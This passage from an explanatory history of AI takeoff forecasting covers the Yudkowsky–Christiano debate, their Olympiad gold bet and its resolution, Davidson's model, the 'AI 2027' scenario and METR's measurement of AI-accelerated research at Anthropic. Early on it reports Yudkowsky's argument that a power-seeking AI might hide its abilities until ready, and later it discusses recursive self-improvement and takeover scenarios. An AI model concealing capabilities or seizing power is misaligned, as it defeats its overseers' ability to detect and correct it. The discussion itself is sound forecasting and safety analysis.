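Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line before an audience on the chat service Discord. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* dates his discussion there with Christiano to 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that growth would speed up through 30% a year to 3,000%, and expected it to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

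His first reason was that GDP is a poor measure of what AI can do. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy, so designing it in an hour would change little. Governments might also keep good self-driving cars off the roads, and he thought AI could destroy the world before ordinary people could buy one. An AI that intended to seize power would not wait for permission, and it might hide its abilities until it was ready. The economy could therefore look normal while AI became steadily more capable.

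This is a strong objection to the GDP criterion, but it doesn't refute the rest of Christiano's argument. Even if regulators held an AI back, its developers and anyone who tested it would still see what it could do. They would miss the warning only if the AI hid its abilities.

Yudkowsky's second reply, about ability itself, returned to the abrupt step from chimpanzees to humans, which he had already used against Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales this step to the history of AI research. If the evolution of animals began 500 million years ago, the seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees are 1.4% of that time. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. The article itself describes the comparison as forced.

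Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so selection could easily leave out a small change that would have made them much better at technology. He argued that companies try to make AI useful and would not overlook such a change for long. The article compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump suddenly when the firm finally sets one up, but few firms make that mistake.

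Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it had stumbled on a small change that brought a huge range of new abilities at once. He concluded that such changes exist and that AI researchers could stumble on one too. He also rejected the idea that AI that is mediocre at improving itself must come long before AI that is great at it, saying the gap might be a month or an hour. He repeated his comparison with a uranium pile near the critical point.

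Events since 2021 have favoured Christiano on one part of this. He had conceded that if the forerunners of powerful AI were like chimpanzees, they would be nearly useless and a fast takeoff would be likely. But companies now sell AI systems that are very useful despite being worse than people at many things. A sudden step could still come later, even after a long period of smooth progress.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

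Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected the near future to look fairly ordinary and Yudkowsky had little use for winnings he could collect only as the world ended. He pointed out that several striking events were more likely under Christiano's forecast than under his own, including the economy doubling in four years and a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train.

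In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the economy grow by over 10% a year for four years in a row. This is a weaker claim than his main one, since four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

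They disagreed enough to bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, under rules that also required its makers to publish it. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and said "at least 16%", without the requirement to publish.

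Christiano's first estimate was 4%. He then looked through ten past contests and found that in some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems. Two of the ten contests looked possible for a very good theorem-proving program, and four more looked "tough but possible". He raised his estimate to 8% and said that he deserved to lose some points for the first estimate.

Paul Christiano published the final terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest it was judged on and work within the contest's time limits.

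| Event, in any of the contests of 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches the gold standard | 8% | 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |

Christiano decided in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It would be the sixth, but the third would count instead if the sixth was geometry, or if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He wanted to avoid problems that look hard to people but that a computer can solve by brute force.

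Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, twice Christiano's 8%, so he would earn one "bit" of credit if it happened. Someone who had trusted the two men equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One reader thought doubling anyone's credibility over this was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

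### Gold in July 2025

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. They needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first. Christiano had said beforehand that he thought silver was much more likely than gold and that a silver would not change his mind.

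A year later DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 of 42 points. The contest's coordinators marked the answers but did not examine the system. DeepMind had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

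OpenAI announced the same score two days earlier, on 19 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not officially entered. OpenAI instead tested an experimental model on the same problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. The programmer Simon Willison copied out the rest of the announcement, in which OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

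Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, argued over the wording of the bet. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano told the traders that by then only the 2025 contest could decide the matter, and in a longer comment there he attributed the confusion to remarks made before he had looked at any problems. The difference in wording did not affect the outcome. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market paid out.

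Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought the event unlikely. Early traders' estimates were closer to the outcome than either man's. One trader wrote in 2022 that they had pushed the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%, which seemed "a steal" at the time.

### The problem nobody's AI solved

Both companies' models failed on the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and the third was number theory. His forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem was therefore right for 2025.

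Christiano's forecast came closer to failing at the 2024 contest. DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem that year, but that problem was a functional equation, which is a kind of algebra. The third problem was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and the system did not solve it. The system also took days. The forecast therefore held in both years, but in 2024 partly because he had written the exception into his rule.

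Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal depended on an unusual set of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". In 2025 five of the six problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that May, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The five easier problems were just enough for gold, so the models could win it without doing anything new for AI. If one of those five had been as hard as a typical hard Olympiad problem, Christiano might have won.

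Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the companies' models had only one attempt and made no logical mistakes in five proofs. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, so the failure on the sixth problem did not mark a lasting limit.

### What the bet can say about takeoff

In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He thought the result would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than slow, predictable improvement from larger models.

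He also explained why the bet had little bearing on the deeper dispute. He expected smooth progress in fields where many people compete and a lot of money is at stake. Few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so a burst of progress would not be surprising once large companies took an interest. The field also had no established trend for the result to break.

The medal shows that AI reached this level sooner than Christiano expected, but it is weaker evidence on whether progress was gradual, since either a smooth, steep improvement or a sudden leap could have brought AI there by 2025. The scores rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, which looks gradual, while the time taken fell from days to hours, which looks less so. Christiano had expected both slow progress and a smooth takeoff, and one reader remarked that this was probably why people confused the two.

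### Experts who expected too little

Most of the failed forecasts in this history had powerful technology arriving too early. The clearest large-scale case of forecasters predicting it too late comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, a few months after Christiano published the bet. Its 169 participants included experts in various risks and "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another.

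The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. All four forecasts have large Brier penalties.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

The Brier score understates the gaps. Yudkowsky gave the event seven times the probability the superforecasters did, so he would have earned almost three bits against them by the measure he and Christiano used.

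The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from renewable energy to nuclear weapons and AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Good general forecasters can therefore match specialists across many subjects and still miss badly on AI.

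Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress on MATH, a set of competition problems used to test AI. One of the traders on the Olympiad gold-medal market linked to a review of their forecasts, which found that one year's progress had been far faster than they predicted. These errors should make people wary of dismissing a forecast about AI just because careful forecasters find it extreme. But they are not evidence for foom, because winning a gold medal in mathematics does not show that an AI has taken over its own redesign.

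### Testing the GDP criterion

Christiano's main forecast is conditional, since it concerns the order of two events, neither of which has happened. It could fail even if AI improves gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that isn't. If the AI part starts small and grows very quickly, it may barely affect the economy's total size until just before it dominates.

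A reply to that post calculates where the line falls, assuming that AI can replace people completely, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to the human level, which nearly doubles the economy, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling. The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows.

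| AI output each year | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before its first one-year doubling |
|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold | 185% |
| Grows 3-fold | 98% |
| Grows 5-fold | 33% |
| Grows 10-fold | 12% |

Christiano's criterion requires 100%. AI that grows tenfold along a smooth curve still falls far short of that. The criterion therefore measures how quickly AI spreads through the economy as well as how suddenly it improves.

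In 2023 Christiano suggested a way to get evidence sooner. He imagined a believer in fast takeoff who thinks that AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Once revenue passes $1 billion, a third of those steps are ruled out, and the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is 3. He thought spending might be a better measure than revenue. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, which by that measure would bring the factor to about 6, though much of that money is being spent in the hope of future revenue.

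One critic objected that people can believe in fast takeoff without taking a view on how much weaker AI will earn. Translation alone is a $60 billion industry, so nobody sensible would have expected AI to earn less than $1 billion. Christiano answered that predicting a fast takeoff also means predicting that weaker AI will not transform the world first. His argument works best against Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario of a team in a basement. By 2021 Yudkowsky allowed that companies might make a lot of money from weaker AI and that a sudden takeoff could still follow.

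AI has barely raised US GDP so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised it by about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock-market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. An economy that doubled in four years would grow by that much in less than two weeks. Furman's figures mostly reflect what people spend because of AI, whereas Christiano's forecast depends on what AI produces. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

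These figures cover only the United States, but they show no sign that a four-year doubling has begun. Yudkowsky expected no such doubling at this stage. Its absence also fits Christiano's forecast if the most powerful AI is still far off, but the sooner such AI arrives, the less likely his forecast is to come true. For example, if world output doubled in 2030 alone, the four-year doubling would have had to start in 2026.

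## Forecasts and measurements of AI speeding up AI research, 2023 to 2026

AI's effects may show up late in national output, so forecasters have increasingly watched AI research itself. They ask how much AI helps people build the next AI, and whether that help grows fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no such help to measure in 2008, but by 2026 AI was doing enough of the research at the leading companies for outsiders to try to measure its contribution.

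### Davidson's model

In January 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff that ranks AI systems by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines the term in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The increase in effective compute from one model to the next is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. For example, a company that doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance quadruples its effective compute.

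The blog Astral Codex Ten explains how Davidson estimated that it would take three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human work to AI that can do all of it. The largest models of 2022 took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, and Davidson used an earlier estimate that human-level AI would take about 10³⁵. The 20% mark had to lie between the two, and he guessed that getting from there to 100% would take between ten times and a billion times more effective compute, most likely about 10,000 times. He expected companies to close the gap partly by spending more, while AI did a growing share of the research. He expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after AI could do all human work.

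A rough calculation by Davidson shows why the last stage goes so fast. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Later doublings are harder, so he assumed that one would take 100 times as much work by the time human-level AI arrived, or four million researcher-years. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so the new AI's owners could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the computers used to train it. Four million researcher-years divided among 100 million copies gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson wrote about a month.

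This calculation already accounts for diminishing returns by including a hundredfold rise in the resources needed, which the number of copies far outweighs. The doubtful assumption is that 100 million researchers could all work at full speed.

Davidson's dates already look late. His central forecast put human-level AI in 2043, and he guessed that investors would not fully recognise AI's potential until about 2034. His three-year takeoff is a separate, conditional forecast, measured from when AI can do 20% of human work. People may recognise that point only afterwards.

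### Whether computers or ideas set the pace

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers, so 100 million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. A large training run takes months, and a chip factory takes years to build. Sceptics therefore expect that adding more researchers would stop helping quite soon. Others reply that AI could concentrate on improving software for the chips that companies already own, which requires no new factories.

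Davidson reduced this dispute to one number from economics, ρ (rho), which describes how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Extra labour always helps when ρ is 0, though less and less, but when ρ is negative the scarcer input eventually caps output. Davidson chose −0.5 because economists had found similar values in what he considered comparable cases.

A simplified version shows how much depends on this choice. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, and labour grows by a factor of L while computing power stays fixed, research speeds up by a factor of (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), which approaches √L as ρ approaches 0.

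| Increase in research labour | Speed of research, ρ = 0 | Speed of research, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Million-fold | 1,000 times | Just under 4 times |

With ρ at −0.5, even unlimited labour would make research only four times as fast without more computers. The argument may have lasted because the two assumptions give fairly similar results at a tenfold increase (top row), so a company could easily mistake one for the other.

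Davidson's full model also lets computing power grow, and it has dozens of other parameters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried changing them. Most changes only moved the date of the explosion, but a set of "conservative" values prevented it.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had tested Christiano's growth criterion against history, later worked at OpenAI and then started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a takeoff might go. In this scenario, an AI company automates programming early in 2027. It uses its AI programmers to develop an AI that can do every part of AI research, including choosing experiments, better than the best people. That AI produces superintelligence by about the end of the year.

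Each stage of automation shortens the next. If people working alone would need five years to get from automated programming to automated research, artificial programmers that made research ten times faster would cut that to six months. The whole takeoff lasts about a year, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale and much slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the forecasters will have been wrong about the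 most likely year, but they never said that it would probably happen by then.

Unlike most of the earlier forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measurable claim with events and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, with more data. Most of the claims without numbers were on schedule.

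The individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on a test of fixing real software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model but only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve. The two figures differ because the curve was drawn incorrectly.

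The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research mattered most for takeoff and was the least accurate. By one reading of the authors' figures, AI was giving research only 17% of the boost they had predicted for that point. Data centres and test scores were closer to the forecast and raised the average. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

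### Asking staff and counting code

A speed-up in research is hard to measure because nobody can see how fast the same people would have worked without AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median estimate for the increase in speed was 3 times. The gain in value may be smaller than the gain in speed because some of the tasks were hardly worth doing before.

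METR had reason to distrust such answers. That month, its review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard people find it to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

Code output, by contrast, can be counted exactly but is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, METR (2026) calculated that if the new code were as good as the old and researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate leaves out any help with the non-coding half of their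 work.

Some people who took fast takeoff seriously disbelieved a claim that Anthropic's model Mythos had made employees four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim taken literally meant that the company would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and writing, without AI. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and wrote that believing it would radically shorten his AI timelines.

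### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the results of research instead of the effort, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing roughly fifteen employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

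The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

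METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

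The figure should be treated with caution, because other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. More frequent model releases can also make progress look faster, which Epoch AI has tried to correct for in its own trend lines.

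Outsiders cannot check much of the rest because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. The case for the 80% figure was redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that distinguishes ordinary progress from self-improvement.

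Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased internal models are on the graph. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised, because the laboratories had been giving similar warnings for some time. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

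Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

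### What it takes to double the pace

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. The argument uses the same inputs as Davidson's model.

Progress in effective compute comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If each used to supply half the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three because METR's figures were so uncertain.

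Better software in turn depends on researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final guess was about tenfold. She compared it to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more useful than having nine extra colleagues. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

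In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption that experimental compute stayed the same. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers, because otherwise their extra ideas will go untested. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To make software improve 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, labour would have to rise more than fivefold. If the company increases labour and compute by the same factor, 2.5 times as much of each is enough.

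He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Under the formula, labour contributes 55% of the gain when both inputs grow equally, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but not an increase in the compute that researchers use for experiments.

Part of this disagreement is about how much to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the result of both. But the distinction matters for the future, because an acceleration that needs ever more computers can go no faster than the company can get them, and regulators could limit that supply. An acceleration that depends only on labour could continue in existing data centres.

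Neither account shows that the process has become self-sustaining. As with the growth equation, a doubled pace could reflect either an acceleration that builds on itself or a single increase to a new steady rate.

### The November 2026 forecast

METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's two main estimates, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of "AI 2027", whose predictions about research speed had looked far too high nine months earlier.

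The forecasters had not expected such a large effect either. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

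| Method | Central date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expected this milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Earlier updates had moved in both directions, including Kokotajlo's own.

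| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also stopped relying solely on the length of task that AI can complete, because nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. They began extrapolating the speed-up that AI gives programmers as well (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

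The four dates in the November table are less independent than they seem. METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecast, and the model's early date comes from discarding every simulation that did not match the report. Fewer than 4% of even the fastest simulations matched, so those that remained had the most extreme assumptions. If the true speed-up from AI was 1.3 times rather than 1.7, the method would still have produced an early date that looked just as precise. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the model's dates moved later. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors.

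This forecast is much easier to score than those of 1999 because it has a date, a fairly clear event and probabilities. By January 2028 anyone will be able to compute its Brier score. A forecaster who gave a 65% chance of AI outperforming top experts by then will get a penalty of 0.12 if it has and 0.42 if it hasn't.

### Byrnes's case for the older picture

All these forecasts assume that superintelligence will come from today's methods. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it would come from different methods, and that Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" was still the right picture. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed with him, and that many of them found the old scenario laughable.

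Byrnes doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent. He thinks the human brain, and the cortex in particular, relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. People all have roughly the same kind of brain, and they can learn anything from industrial design to law without an engineer adapting it for each job, so a machine with the same learning method could too.

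He makes the unusual prediction that once a brain-like machine does anything impressive that language models cannot, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He says "AI 2027" allows for millions of person-years. He argues that language models become useful early because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like machine would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Most of the research would go into making it competent at all, and once it was competent, it would be close to surpassing everyone.

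Greenblatt replied that a weak version of the new method would come first, as with most technologies. Companies would combine it with language models and run it in their largest data centres long before anybody could make it work on a home computer. He expected someone to automate big parts of AI research on a very large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics chip. Even in Go, by his rough estimate, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute. He guessed that takeoff would take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

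Byrnes granted that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for long, but pointed out that it happens, as with wheeled suitcases, which appeared long after both wheels and suitcases existed. Another reader argued that the brain must consist of many separately useful parts, because evolution can keep a change only if it is useful straight away. A third answered that somebody copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines.

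This last point is a fair defence of the possibility of a sudden jump, but it gives no reason to think that the missing piece is small or that a small team will find it. Byrnes's claim is also conditional on a discovery that nobody has made, so the success of language models cannot refute it. But if language models automate much of AI research first, a new method will appear in a world that already has powerful AI and enormous data centres, and AI systems may be the ones that discover it.

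### Foom compared with events in 2026

| The foom scenario | The world in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One small team leaves everyone else behind | Several companies have models of similar ability |
| The AI needs little hardware at first | The leaders depend on data centres that take around two years to build |
| The AI improves mainly by its own efforts | People and AI do the research together |
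| Ability explodes in weeks or hours | Large gains come over months |
| The world learns of it too late | Companies, outside evaluators and forecasters issue public warnings |

The bottom row needs some qualification. METR could see the acceleration only because Anthropic gave it access, and the most informative evidence remains secret. A company that kept its best models private and gave outsiders no access could still surprise the public.

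Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, show how quickly abilities can change. At the test's release, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

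A rise from almost nothing to 70% in eight months is very fast, though a score can rise faster than the underlying ability once a model becomes good enough for tasks of that difficulty. But at least two companies reached that level at about the same time. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. In a foom, one company would have reached that level while the other was still near 1%.

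OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, looks more like the sudden advances in the early predictions. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) also describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had built on an outside mathematician's unpublished method.

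Eighty-eight hours is well within the timescale of a foom, but many agents worked in parallel for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Mathematical proofs suit parallel work because thousands of agents can try different approaches at once, and a computer can check each step without building or training anything.

The 88 hours of work gave OpenAI a proof about fluids but did not improve its AI, because a trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. To turn new ideas into a more capable model, a company has to test them on its chips, find the ones that still work at a larger scale and use them to train a new model, which can take months. The new model can start work on its successor only after that. The Navier–Stokes result therefore supports one half of Davidson's calculation, in which a company can suddenly apply a vast amount of artificial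 labour to a problem. The other half, about how long that labour has to wait for experiments, is still in dispute.

People can also postpone a large training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

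In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If large training runs set the pace of progress, the postponement should be close to six weeks. The estimate makes sense only if most of the work that matters continues during the delay, at Anthropic or at its competitors.

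## Lessons forecasters draw from the record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many readers were frightened mainly because the claim came from Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

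### How far to trust someone who has been badly wrong

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. But he thought an exaggerated estimate could lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious, or put them off the subject.

As evidence, Garfinkel listed cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had been dramatic and overconfident. The clearest were the early failed forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI. He also listed Yudkowsky's confidence in foom, his belief that his early arguments about AI risk were close to decisive, and his use of "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from theorems about rational choice. Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He hoped the selection was fair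 because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

A list like this can show that somebody has made serious mistakes, but not how often. The foom example also relies on Hanson's figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Garfinkel gave Yudkowsky's more cautious answer only in a footnote, where he added that ten would also be extreme.

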